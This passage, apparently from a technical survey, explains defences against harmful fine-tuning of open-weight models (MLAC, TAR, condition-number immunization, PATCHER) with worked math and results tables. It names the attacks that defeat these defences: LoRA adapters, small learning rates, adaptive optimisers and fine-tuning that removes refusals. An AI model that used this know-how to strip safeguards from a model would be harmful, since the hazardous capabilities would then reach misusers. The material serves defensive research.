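The first-order approximation keeps only $\nabla L_h(\theta_K)$. That would be the whole gradient if the attacker added the same displacement $\Delta$ to whatever weights the developer released. But a real attacker computes his steps from the weights he downloads, so $\Delta$ depends on those weights.

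In game theory, the omitted part is the follower's response. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2020), in *Implicit Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, work out the gradient that a leader should use. Let $f_1$ be the leader's cost, $f_2$ the follower's cost, and let $D_1$ and $D_2$ stand for derivatives with respect to the leader's and the follower's move. At a best response the follower's gradient $D_2 f_2$ is zero. When the leader moves a little, the follower has to move just enough to make it zero again. Adding the effect of this adjustment on the leader's cost gives

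$$D f_1 = D_1 f_1 - (D_{21} f_2)^{\top} (D_2^2 f_2)^{-1} D_2 f_1.$$

Here $D_{21} f_2$ describes how the leader's move changes the follower's gradient, and $D_2^2 f_2$ is the follower's Hessian. If both players moved at the same time, the leader would have no response to anticipate and would use $D_1 f_1$ alone. The first-order approximation makes the same simplification, but for a few gradient steps instead of a full best response. A developer who uses it trains as if the attacker's updates did not depend on the weights.

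Experiments provide evidence that the follower's response matters. In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016), Metz, Poole and colleagues trained a generator, which produces artificial data, against a discriminator, which tries to tell that data from real data. In ordinary training, the generator often produced only one kind of output and switched to another when the discriminator learned to detect it. Differentiating through several future steps of the discriminator largely fixed this. On a small artificial dataset, they also ran the discriminator's extra steps without differentiating through them, as the first-order approximation does, and the generator did worse than with the full gradient.

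Metz and colleagues also note that the omitted part shrinks to zero as the follower gets closer to a full best response. The generator still gets a useful gradient from the remaining part. A defender of weights, however, gets no gradient from a simulated attack that reaches a minimum of the loss, because both parts of the defender's gradient contain $\nabla L_h(\theta_K)$, which is zero there. MLAC's average over all the attacked copies should help, since the copies from early in the attack still have a nonzero gradient.

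In ordinary meta-learning the shortcut often costs little. Nichol and colleagues recount that the researchers who introduced it found it worked nearly as well as the exact gradient on a standard image-recognition test. Their own analysis suggests why. When the learning rate times the number of steps is small, the two gradients average to

$$g_{\text{exact}} \approx A - 2K\eta B, \qquad g_{\text{first-order}} \approx A - K\eta B.$$

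$A$ is the ordinary gradient of the loss before any fine-tuning. $B$ is the direction that makes gradients from different batches agree more, so that a step on one batch also helps with the others. When a defender raises the harmful loss, following $A$ makes the model worse at the harmful task before fine-tuning, and subtracting $B$ makes the task harder to learn. A first-order defender uses both terms but gives $B$ half its correct weight. This error doesn't average out with more training, and *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) describes the bias as irreducible.

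### A worked case with one weight

When the learning rate is not small compared with the curvature, the two gradients can differ by much more than a factor of two. Let the harmful loss be

$$L_h = \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 25 \cdot d^2,$$

where $d$ is the distance of a single weight from the value the attacker wants. The weight starts at a distance of 1, so the loss starts at 12.5. The gradient is $25d$, and each attack step multiplies $d$ by $1 - 25\eta$.

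An attacker with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies the distance by −1.5 at each step, so he overshoots further each time. After four steps the distance is about 5.1 and the loss is about 320. With a learning rate of 0.02 he halves the distance at each step, and after four steps the loss is about 0.05. The boundary between the two outcomes is a learning rate of $2/25 = 0.08$. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, that a gradient step lowers the loss if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the largest curvature.

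Now suppose the curvature was originally 5 and a developer raised it to 25 by training against an attacker with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Curvature | Loss before the attack | After four steps at 0.1 | After four steps at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.01 | 1.08 |
| 25 | 12.5 | 320 | 0.05 |

The defence completely stops the simulated attacker, but it helps an attacker who uses a learning rate of 0.02. He now ends up with a loss of 0.05 instead of 1.08, because the steeper slope makes his small steps longer. Anyone can get past a defence that works through steep curvature by lowering the learning rate.

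The learned learning rate in MLAC is a partial remedy. At a rate of 0.1, the simulated attacker's loss would fall if the rate fell, so the attacker's updates would lower the rate to 0.04, where a single step takes the weight exactly to its target. The defender would then get no credit for steepness. This works only if the attacker's parameters adapt faster than the defender changes the curvature. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) studies a follower who takes gradient steps instead of finding a best response, and its convergence proof assumes that the leader learns more slowly than the follower. In MLAC the attacker's head and learning rate get one update per round, as do the defender's weights, so the developer has to choose step sizes that let the attacker keep up.

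In the same example, four attack steps at a rate of 0.02 multiply any shift in the starting weight by $0.5^4 = 0.0625$. The exact gradient includes this factor, but the first-order approximation replaces it with 1, so a first-order defender overestimates the benefit of moving the starting weight by a factor of 16.

With a single weight and an attacker who doesn't overshoot, only the size of the gradient is wrong, and a smaller step size would compensate. With two weights, the direction can also be wrong. For example, the second weight could also be at a distance of 1 but have a curvature of only 1. After four steps at 0.02, the gradients of the harmful loss are then as follows.

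| Gradient | Along the steep direction | Along the shallow direction |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| First-order | 1.56 | 0.92 |

The exact gradient points mostly along the shallow direction, where about 92% of any distance the defender adds survives the attack. The first-order gradient points mostly along the steep direction, where only about 6% survives.

Overshooting can give the first-order gradient the wrong sign. Three steps at a learning rate of 0.1 multiply the distance by about −3.4, which puts the attacked weight on the far side of the target. The exact gradient is about 285, but the first-order gradient is about −84. A defender who follows the first-order gradient moves the released weight towards the attacker's target and lowers the loss the defence was supposed to raise.

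### Uneven curvature

With one weight, some learning rate always suits the attacker, whatever the curvature. With many weights, a single learning rate has to suit every direction at once. The steepest direction limits the rate, and progress along the shallowest direction is then slow. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, base a defence on this. The condition number $\kappa$ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest, and for a bowl-shaped loss and a suitable constant rate, the weights after $t$ steps satisfy

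$$\lVert \theta_t - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \Big(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\Big)^{t} \, \lVert \theta_0 - \theta^* \rVert^2,$$

where $\theta^*$ is the attacker's optimum. With a condition number of 100, the right-hand side falls by only 1% per step.

Their training adds one penalty that raises the condition number of the harmful task and another that lowers it for the task the model should keep, without simulating an attack. Their theory covers a linear feature extractor and an attacker who trains only a new head, though they report that the method also worked on deep image-recognition networks. The theory also shows that the method must fail if the harmful data and the permitted data vary most along the same directions, in the same order, because no feature extractor can then make one task hard to learn and the other easy.

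Nguyen and colleagues object that the inequality is only an upper bound, so fine-tuning can be much faster than it implies. For example, with curvatures of 25 and 0.25 (a condition number of 100) and a distance of 1 in each direction, the steep direction accounts for 12.5 of the total loss of 12.625. One step at a rate of 0.04 removes that 12.5, so the attacker eliminates 99% of the loss while hardly moving along the shallow direction.

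The condition number helps the defender only if a large part of the harmful loss lies along the shallow direction. If the distance along that direction is 10 instead of 1, it contributes 12.5 to the loss, as much as the steep direction, but its gradient is only a tenth as large. The attacker must keep the learning rate below 0.08, so each step reduces the shallow distance by less than 2%. At a rate of 0.04, the loss is still about 1.7 after 100 steps. Nguyen and colleagues add this condition. The released model should have a high condition number and also sit on a plateau of the harmful loss, where the gradient is small.

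A plateau alone is not enough to slow an attacker. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that a flat loss lets the attacker use a larger learning rate. In the example, an attacker who faced only the shallow direction could choose a rate of 4 and finish in one step. The attack is slow because the steep direction rules out such a large rate.

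Making the curvature uneven works as a defence only if the attacker uses the same learning rate in every direction. Some optimisers estimate the curvature and adjust their steps to it, and Rosati and colleagues found that these undid earlier defences very easily. They also tested ten earlier defences against relearning, and all ten failed under standard fine-tuning once they varied the learning rate.

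Their own defence takes steepness to an extreme. It multiplies some of the largest singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its input) of a few weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the effect, so the model's outputs barely change. When they multiplied these values by 10,000 in an unlearned version of Llama-3.1-8B, relearning broke down at all five learning rates they tried. They don't claim that this would stop a determined attacker, who could merge the added layers back into the original ones. They prove that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo a broad class of defences that work by slowing training, though doing so makes the model larger.

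### Blocking gender recognition in biographies

A fair test of MLAC therefore has to let the attacker choose the learning rate, and Henderson and colleagues did so. They used BERT-tiny, a very small version of the language model BERT, and the professional biographies in which they had replaced the gendered pronouns. The desired task was to recognise a person's profession. The harmful task was to recognise their gender, which stood in for a government using text to identify members of a group it persecutes. They trained the defence for 50,000 rounds.

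The test attacker had a small sample of biographies and ran 50 fine-tuning trials. A search program chose the learning rate, batch size, maximum number of steps and which layers to freeze. The attacker could compare settings on the full evaluation set, which is an unrealistic advantage for someone with only a few training examples. The researchers repeated the search six times with different random seeds and samples.

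After this attack, the defended model recognised gender about as well as a randomly initialised network, at every sample size tested. On the data measure of the attacker's advantage, MLAC came close to the best result a defence could achieve. Choosing a better learning rate did not let the attacker overcome the defence, so the defence can't have worked only by making training diverge at one rate.

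They compared MLAC with plain adversarial censoring, an older method that trains an extra layer to predict the unwanted attribute, here gender, and adjusts the features to make that layer fail. Adversarial censoring is equivalent to MLAC with zero attack steps and no calibration. It had no apparent effect on the accuracy the attacker reached after fine-tuning. The method hides gender from a classifier that reads the current features, but an attacker who fine-tunes the model can change those features.

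The number of simulated attack steps, or inner steps, mattered a great deal. With 16 inner steps, the defended model stayed near the level of a random network, even though the test attacker could take up to 1,000 steps. Calibration gave only a modest average improvement across runs with 0, 4 and 16 inner steps.

The result for 16 steps is encouraging because it is impractical for a defender to simulate attacks as long as real ones. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the defender's training finds weights from which training on the harmful task leads to a poor local optimum or a saddle point, where gradient steps make little progress. Rosati and colleagues doubt that this can work in general, since theory suggests that bad local minima are rare in deep networks and computationally intractable to find, and that an attacker can escape them by adding noise to the training.

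A simpler explanation for why 1,000 steps didn't help may be that the attacker had few examples. Once a model fits them, further steps on the same examples teach it little about new biographies. If the attacker was limited by data, we can't infer from the experiment how the defence would fare against someone with plenty of data and 1,000 steps to train on it. Measuring the compute advantage as well would have addressed this.

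After fine-tuning on a few examples, the defended model recognised professions better than both the ordinary BERT-tiny and a random network. But the comparison favours the defended model because, as the researchers acknowledge, MLAC had already trained it on that task. They did not test whether honest users could still fine-tune the model for tasks that were absent from its training, which many people download open-weight models mainly to do.

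The experiment also covers only one small model and one pair of tasks. The simulated and real attackers drew their examples from the same collection of biographies, whereas an attacker in practice would use their own data. The search did not include adapters such as LoRA, and Henderson and colleagues list stronger attackers, related datasets and larger models as future work. Larger models are particularly hard for this method because differentiating through 16 attack steps takes far more computation for a model with billions of weights than for BERT-tiny.

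## Tampering Attack Resistance for large language models

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) applies MLAC's two loops to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. Tamirisa and colleagues used the first-order approximation to make this computationally feasible. They also chose a different loss for the outer loop and started from a model that had already undergone unlearning. They released the method in August 2024, then published revised results from retrained models in February 2025 after finding hazardous text in data that was supposed to be harmless.

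Because the program doesn't differentiate through the attack, the inner loop can contain any procedure that returns altered weights. Mantas Mazeika, who presented the work of Tamirisa and colleagues in October 2024, pointed out that the attack doesn't have to be an optimisation process. The team used only fine-tuning, however.

### Random mapping

Before any simulated attack, TAR removes the hazardous knowledge with an unlearning method called random mapping. Each token in the vocabulary gets its own fixed vector of random numbers. Training then turns the model's activations on hazardous text towards these vectors, at every layer. If $h_t$ is the model's activation vector at token $t$ in some layer and $r_t$ is that token's random vector, the loss is

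$$L = \Big[\,1 - \frac{|h_t \cdot r_t|}{\lVert h_t \rVert \, \lVert r_t \rVert}\,\Big] + L_{\text{LM}}(\theta;\ D_{\text{retain}}),$$

with the bracket averaged over the hazardous text. The fraction is 1 when the two vectors lie along the same line and 0 when they are at right angles. $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss, here on permitted text, and it keeps the model able to write about everything else.

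Normally, a model's activations at the word "culture" depend on the words before it, which show whether the text is about bacteria or opera. The random target vector depends only on the word itself, so if a model matched its targets perfectly, the direction of its activations would contain no information about the context. The model would then have little information for predicting the next word.

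Random mapping alone lowered accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to guessing. Fine-tuning attacks then raised it back to 61.6% on average. TAR's second stage is meant to prevent this recovery, so the first stage doesn't need to resist tampering, and a developer could replace random mapping with another unlearning method.

### The simulated attacks

For biosecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues simulate six attacks by combining three choices of training data with two learning rates, $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and $4 \times 10^{-5}$. The first choice is 7,558 passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, that another language model labelled as cellular biology. The second is 54,258 passages from a public biology dataset. In the third, the attacker trains on permitted text and then switches to the cellular biology passages at a random point, on average two-thirds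 of the way through.

Each attack is 64 steps of full fine-tuning with the AdamW optimiser, in batches of 64 examples. No attack trains an adapter or uses a learning rate below $2 \times 10^{-5}$.

The chemical and cybersecurity versions follow the same pattern, except that an attack that trains only on permitted text replaces the one that uses the second biology dataset. The chemical data is a private collection, and the cybersecurity data is about 18,000 write-ups of solutions to hacking competitions.

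The simulated attackers train on 80% of the hazardous text. The defender keeps the other 20% to measure how well each attack worked, since Nichol and colleagues found that first-order meta-learning does worse without a proper held-out batch.

### One round of TAR

A round of the outer loop goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch from the held-out hazardous text.
2. Draw one of the six attacks, copy the weights and start running the attack on the copy.
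3. Every few steps (every fourth, for example), compute the gradient of the tamper-resistance loss at the copy's current weights, using the held-out batch, and add it to a running total.
4. After 64 steps, discard the copy and go back to the original weights.
5. Compute the gradient of the retain loss there, on a batch of permitted text.
6. Update the original weights with a weighted sum of the two gradients.

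With a measurement at every fourth step there are 16 of them, and the combined update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \rho \Big[ \lambda_{\text{TR}} \cdot \frac{1}{16} \sum_{k = 4, 8, \dots, 64} \nabla L_{\text{TR}}(\theta_k) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{retain}} \nabla L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) \Big],$$

where $\theta_k$ is the attacked copy after $k$ steps and $\rho$ is the outer loop's step size.

The retain loss is the next-token loss on permitted text plus, as in RMU, the squared distance between the model's current activations and its activations at the end of the first stage. The next-token loss alone would let the activations drift as long as predictions on the retain set stayed good. In an earlier version of their experiments, Tamirisa and colleagues found that leaving out the distance term lowered the defended model's MMLU score from 54.9% to 49.6%.

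They trained for 750 rounds with $\lambda_{\text{retain}} = 1$. The weight $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ was 4 for biosecurity and cybersecurity and 3 for chemical security. At 64 attack steps per round, training included 48,000 attack steps, 96 times as many as one of the 500-step attacks they later used as tests.

### Many attacks from one path

Like MLAC, TAR measures the loss along the attacker's path to account for attackers who stop early. Running a separate attack for each of the 16 lengths would take 544 steps per round, but a single 64-step attack covers them all. After 20 steps, for example, the copy has exactly the weights that a 20-step attack with the same data and learning rate would have produced.

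The drawback of this saving is that the 16 attacks share their data and learning rate, so they give the defender less information than 16 separate attacks would. Each round includes only one of the six kinds of attack, so the updates reflect the average over all six only after many rounds.

Reusing the path also creates a memory problem. Normally, a program would compute all the losses before taking one gradient of their average. This would require storing the intermediate results of all 16 measurements at once, which is not feasible for a model with billions of weights on reasonable hardware. TAR instead takes the gradient of each loss immediately, adds it to a running total and frees the memory. This works because the first-order approximation applies every gradient directly to the original weights.

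Even so, the program must store the original weights, the attacked copy, the copy's gradient, the running total and the two extra numbers per weight that AdamW keeps. At two bytes per number, a model with 8 billion weights needs 96 gigabytes, excluding activations and the outer loop's optimiser. Tamirisa and colleagues split this data over eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes each and moved the outer optimiser's numbers to main memory during each attack. They list scaling to larger models among the method's unsolved problems. By the same arithmetic, a model with 120 billion weights would need about 1.4 terabytes.

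### Raising entropy instead of cross-entropy

MLAC trains the defender to raise the attacker's loss, which for a language model is the usual next-token loss (cross-entropy). Tamirisa and colleagues found two problems with this choice. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so maximising it can make training diverge. The defender also learned to make the attacker's loss explode in the first few steps of the simulated attack, after which the loss fell and stayed low.

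The lack of a limit on the loss could explain both faults, but the attacker still recovered quickly when the loss was capped. Suppose the loss is 60 at two of the 16 measurements and 2 at the other 14. The average is 9.25, which beats a steady loss of 9, even though the attacker ends up with a working model. A cap stops a few high values from raising the average this way.

They therefore changed what the defender maximises. The tamper-resistance loss for unlearning is the negative of the entropy of the model's predictions, averaged over the tokens in the held-out batch. For one prediction $p$ over the vocabulary, the entropy is

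$$H(p) = -\sum_{v} p(v) \log p(v).$$

Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token and highest when every token is equally likely. Llama-3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the maximum entropy is $\log 128{,}256 \approx 11.76$.

The two losses favor different models. For a vocabulary of only four tokens, the table compares a model that is confident in a wrong token with one that assigns equal probability to all four.

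| Prediction | Probability of the correct token | Cross-entropy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and wrong | 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.02 |
| Uniform | 25% | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Maximising cross-entropy favours the confident model, while maximising entropy favours the uniform one. The confident model has the flipped-labels problem again, since an attacker might need only a few steps to recover a correct token that the model has merely suppressed. Tamirisa and colleagues don't test this explanation. They describe their aim as keeping the attacker's loss high throughout fine-tuning, rather than only raising its starting value.

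Maximum entropy also makes the attacker's loss constant. If every token has a probability of one in 128,256, the cross-entropy is 11.76 for any text. During training, the entropy eventually stayed near its maximum at every step of the simulated attacks.

The effect lasted well beyond 64 steps. In one biosecurity attack on the finished model, at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, the entropy stayed close to the maximum for about 200 steps. The attacker's loss never fell below 7 in 1,000 steps, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 1,100 for the correct token. Against a model treated with LLMU, an ordinary unlearning method, the same attack brought the loss down to the level where hazardous knowledge returns in under 20 steps. (With other orderings of the attacker's data, the plateau was reliable only for the first 500 steps.)

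They also adapted MLAC to Llama-3. Training diverged until they capped the cross-entropy at 11.76. With the cap, MLAC's average post-attack accuracy on biosecurity was 50.6%, compared with 35.2% for TAR.

### Accuracy after fine-tuning attacks

The main tests used 26 attacks for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other domains, with 500 steps per attack by default. Tamirisa and colleagues varied the data, optimiser, learning rate, schedule and batch size, and included two attacks that trained adapters. They ran every attack with three random seeds and averaged the results. The table gives percentage accuracy on the WMDP questions, where lower is safer and guessing scores 25%.

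| Domain | No defence | RMU, before and after attack | LLMU, before and after attack | TAR, before and after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 31.2 → 64.9 | 29.9 → 61.3 | 28.1 → 35.2 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 30.1 → 44.3 | 28.4 → 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 → 42.2 | 27.6 → 41.3 | 23.6 → 28.6 |

Before the attacks, all three methods leave the model scoring close to random guessing. After the attacks, RMU and LLMU have lost most of their effect, while TAR has kept most of its effect but loses some general knowledge. The undefended model scores much lower on chemical security and cybersecurity than on biosecurity, so an attacker has less knowledge to recover in those two domains. The average attack on TAR recovered 22% of the gap between guessing and the undefended model's score in biosecurity, 9% in chemical security and 17% in cybersecurity.

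Some of the test attacks were too weak to distinguish the defences. One chemical security attack, which combined permitted and hazardous text at the higher learning rate, left TAR at 23%, LLMU at 25% and RMU at 29%. Attacks like this lower the average for every method.

### The attacks that succeeded

The biosecurity average of 35.2% combines two distinct groups of results. Eighteen of the 26 attacks left the model between 24% and 30%, so they recovered almost nothing. The other eight reached between 43% and 68%.

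| Biosecurity attack on TAR | Accuracy after the attack (%) |
|---|---|
| Hazardous text seen in training, AdamW, at the simulated learning rates | 25, 25 |
| Hazardous text never used in training | 24, 24 |
| Permitted text only | 24, 24 |
| Permitted and hazardous text combined | 30, 28 |
| Batches of 32 or 128 instead of 64 | 24 to 28 |
| Adadelta, another optimiser | 43, 44 |
| Schedule that repeatedly lowers the learning rate and resets it | 53, 52 |
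| Learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$, a tenth of the lowest in training | 60, 61 |
| LoRA adapters of rank 16 | 68, 62 |

The defence was impressively robust to new data, but not to changes in the attacker's method. The unseen hazardous text was the corpus that accompanies the WMDP biosecurity questions, which has nearly 600,000 passages, while the defender had trained on much less hazardous biology text. A developer may therefore not need the most dangerous material to build the defence.

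Tamirisa and colleagues report near-random accuracy for nearly all attacks. In biosecurity, this holds for 18 of the 26 attacks, and an attacker can choose from the other eight. The strongest, an adapter attack, reaches 68% accuracy, which recovers about 95% of the gap between guessing and the undefended model. The average accuracy also depends on how many attacks of each kind the testers include. If adapter attacks had made up half of the biosecurity attacks instead of two in 26, the average would have been about 49%.

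Adapters were also the best or joint best attack in the other domains, reaching 38% in chemical security and 36% in cybersecurity. This weakness is serious because LoRA is the cheapest common way to fine-tune a model, so many attackers would try it first. Tamirisa and colleagues say TAR is vulnerable to adapters and unfamiliar learning rates because it is sensitive to which attacks it simulates.

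The low learning rate's success resembles the example with one weight, where training against large steps left the model open to an attacker who took small ones. The schedule that repeatedly lowers the rate would benefit in the same way. But a rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$ left the chemical and cybersecurity models between 25% and 30%, so a low rate doesn't always defeat TAR. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

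Where TAR kept accuracy on hazardous knowledge low, the attacked model's general knowledge was also low. In the terms of Zloczower and colleagues, this looks more like self-destruction than anchoring. Tamirisa and colleagues consider the low general knowledge acceptable because keeping the model working is the attacker's job. In preliminary experiments, many of the ordinary unlearning methods left the attacked model's general knowledge intact.

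### Removing parts of the method

To find out what each stage contributes, they trained versions of the biosecurity defence without one of them.

| Version | Accuracy before attack (%) | Average accuracy after attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Random mapping only | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| Simulated attacks only | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| Both (TAR) | 28.1 | 35.2 |

Of the two stages, training against simulated attacks provides nearly all of the resistance to tampering, since leaving out random mapping raises the post-attack average by only 0.3 points. Random mapping makes the released model safe before anyone attacks it. The outer loss can't be relied on for this because it is computed only on copies that have already been through some attack steps.

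The version without random mapping has a hazardous accuracy of 47.3% as released and 35.5% after the average attack, so someone who wanted the knowledge would do better not to fine-tune it. This fits the idea that the simulated attacks teach the model to perform badly after fine-tuning rather than to lack the knowledge.

A developer can also adjust $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ to trade usefulness for resistance. Lowering it from 4 to 1 weakened resistance, raising post-attack accuracy from 35.2% to 39.9%, but increased the MMLU score from 54.7% to 62.5%.

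Tamirisa and colleagues also varied the length of the simulated attack. They trained versions with inner loops of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps and ran a 1,000-step attack against each. With longer inner loops, the attacker's loss stayed higher and its plateau lasted longer. They conclude that a defender can increase robustness by using more compute, and chose 64 steps as a compromise. The comparison covers only the attacker's loss on held-out text, and they note that a fall in this loss often, but not always, restores accuracy on the WMDP questions.

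### Patching a known weakness

During development, TAR repeatedly failed against attacks that combined hazardous text with permitted text. At that point, every simulated biosecurity attack trained on hazardous text from start to finish, and the model had no defence against the combination. After 500 steps of the combined attack, accuracy on the biosecurity questions was 58.7%.

Tamirisa and colleagues responded by adding a simulated attacker that trains on permitted text before switching to hazardous text. With this attacker in the training set, the 500-step combined attack reached only 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%.

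The combined attack accounts for only two of the 26, at two learning rates. Most of the fall in the average came from the other 24, whose own average fell from about 44% to 36%, so learning to withstand one new attack also helped against others. The patch also covered a different sequence from the one used in training. According to the paper's appendix, the test version reversed the order, with hazardous text for the first 40% of the steps and permitted text for the rest. In that order, the permitted text may help the attacker repair a model that the hazardous steps have damaged.

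They suggest that future work could "easily" fix the weakness to adapters and unfamiliar learning rates in the same way. They didn't test this, but it is plausible because the patch worked with a simulated attack of only 64 steps. Adding attacks would, however, mean less training against each one unless the developer trained for longer. With six attacks and 750 rounds, the model trains against each attack about 125 times, and doubling the number of attacks would halve that.

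The larger limitation is that the developers had to find the attack before release. Their final test suite included some of the attacks that had broken earlier versions, so a good result against one of those shows that the patch worked, but is weaker evidence of resistance to attacks that nobody has thought of.

### Refusals and the preference loss

Maximum entropy would make no sense for refusals, because a model that refuses has to produce a clear sentence. For this safeguard, TAR takes its outer loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Here the better answer $y_r$ is a refusal and the worse answer $y_h$ complies with the harmful request $x$. In its usual form, the loss at the attacked weights $\theta_k$ is

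$$L_{\text{TR}}(\theta_k) = -\log \sigma \Big( \beta \Big[ \log \frac{p_{\theta_k}(y_r \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_{\theta_k}(y_h \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x)} \Big] \Big).$$

The reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before TAR, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the attacked copy gives both answers the same probabilities as the reference model, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls when the copy shifts probability towards the refusal and rises when the copy shifts it towards the harmful answer. The reference model never changes, so Tamirisa and colleagues compute its probabilities once before training and don't have to keep the model in memory.

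The simulated attacker fine-tunes for 64 steps on the answers that people rejected in Anthropic's public dataset of preferences between chatbot responses. It uses three learning rates, including $2 \times 10^{-6}$, which the biosecurity training did not include. The outer loop runs for 100 rounds with $\lambda_{\text{TR}} = 0.1$. A further 100 steps of ordinary fine-tuning then restore some of the model's usefulness.

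Each of the five attacks made ten training passes over 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful instructions. The researchers then measured the attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, using prompts designed to get past refusals. The table includes representation rerouting, a defence against such prompts that pushes the model's activations on harmful requests away from their original directions. All three versions start from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

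| Model | Attack success rate before fine-tuning (%) | Average after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 14.7 | 72.5 |
| Representation rerouting | 1.4 | 84.8 |
| TAR | 31.4 | 63.9 |

TAR improves on ordinary refusal training by 8.6 points, far less than its effect on unlearning, and an attacker still succeeds nearly two times in three. TAR is also the easiest of the three to misuse without fine-tuning. Harmful requests succeed 31.4% of the time before the attack, more than double the rate for the original model, so someone who relies on prompts alone is better off with the defended version. Tamirisa and colleagues say that this rate was not a priority and suggest combining TAR with a stronger initial safeguard such as representation rerouting.

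By the end of training, the model preferred the refusal in nearly every pair, at every step of the simulated attacks, but the defence still failed most of the time against the test attackers. The DPO loss compares two fixed answers, and a model can rank a refusal above one particular harmful answer and still write a different harmful one. The test attackers also used different data and trained for longer, about 170 steps in most cases.

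## Stronger simulated attackers and cheaper substitutes

TAR runs 64 attack steps for every update of the defended weights, and its defence still fails against attacks that use adapters or certain learning rates. To improve on this, a developer can strengthen the simulated attack by making it longer or letting it adapt. The developer can also replace the simulated fine-tuning run with a training objective that takes only a few gradients to compute.

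Long simulations are easiest to run on small models. *SOPHON* (2024) pursues MLAC's aim in image classifiers and generators. It trains the released model to work as before but be difficult to fine-tune for a restricted task. The tests covered seven restricted tasks, six model architectures, three fine-tuning methods and five optimisers, with various learning rates and batch sizes. Fine-tuning a protected model took about as much work as training from scratch, and sometimes more.

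SOPHON's result concerns the compute advantage, which Henderson and colleagues defined but did not measure. The defence comes close to the maximum possible advantage, which is limited by the compute needed to train a model from scratch. That maximum is low for many image tasks, because many people have enough compute to train a small classifier themselves.

### One attack for a thousand updates

For a language model, most of the expense comes from running a new attack for each update. PATCHER, the method in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, uses each simulated attack for 1,000 updates. One loop goes as follows:

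1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on harmful answers for 300 steps.
2. Subtract the original weights from the attacked ones. The difference $\delta$ is the attack vector.
3. Train the original weights on refusals for 1,000 steps, adding $\delta$ to them for part of the loss.

The loss in the third step is

$$L(\theta) = \alpha \, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1 - \alpha) \, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta),$$

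where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the next-token loss on refusals to harmful requests and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The first term trains the model to refuse even after the attack, and the second keeps the released model refusing. Nothing in the loss directly makes harmful answers harder to learn. In the terms of Zloczower and colleagues, the aim is anchoring, not self-destruction.

The first-order approximation treats the attacker's displacement as independent of the released weights. PATCHER applies this assumption for 1,000 updates at a time. It runs a 300-step simulated attack, then adds the same displacement $\delta$ to the defender's current weights at each of those updates before attacking again. Fifteen loops take 4,500 attack steps for 15,000 updates, or 0.3 steps per update. Running a new attack for each update would take 4.5 million steps.

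The paper justifies long attacks with a bound on the relative error $\sigma$ of the defender's gradient:

$$\sigma \le \eta \big[ M_h T_{\text{test}} + M_s G \, (T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}}) \big] + O(\eta^2).$$

$T_{\text{test}}$ and $T_{\text{train}}$ are the lengths of the real and simulated attacks, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $M_h$ and $M_s$ bound the curvature of the harmful loss and the refusal loss, and $G$ bounds the size of the harmful gradient relative to the refusal gradient. Lengthening the simulated attack shrinks the second term. The first term remains even when the two lengths match, because it is the error from ignoring the attacker's response. Reusing the attack vector for $k$ updates adds an error proportional to $\eta^2 T k$, where $T$ is the length of the attack, so moderate reuse adds little error when the learning rate is small.

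The bound assumes plain gradient descent and a real attacker who uses the same data and learning rate as the simulated one. It therefore supports simulating longer attacks, but it does not cover an attacker who changes the optimizer, data or learning rate.

Experiments also showed that longer simulated attacks give more protection. Attacks of up to 50 steps gave little. Robustness improved quickly between 50 and 300 steps, with smaller gains beyond that. Reusing vectors did more harm than the theory suggests. On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from 8.8% when each vector was used for 200 updates to 11.0% for 500 and 18.2% for 1,000.

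Step counts from different papers are not directly comparable. PATCHER's simulated attacker trains on four examples per step, or 1,200 in 300 steps. TAR's biosecurity attacker trains on 64 per step, or 4,096 in 64 steps, and uses higher learning rates.

### PATCHER's results

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, and further tests used Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B. The researchers started from base models and taught them to follow instructions but not to refuse. The test attacker then fine-tuned all the weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 school mathematics problems. The harmful examples came from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions and answers. The simulated attacker's data also came from BeaverTails, but the two attackers used different examples.

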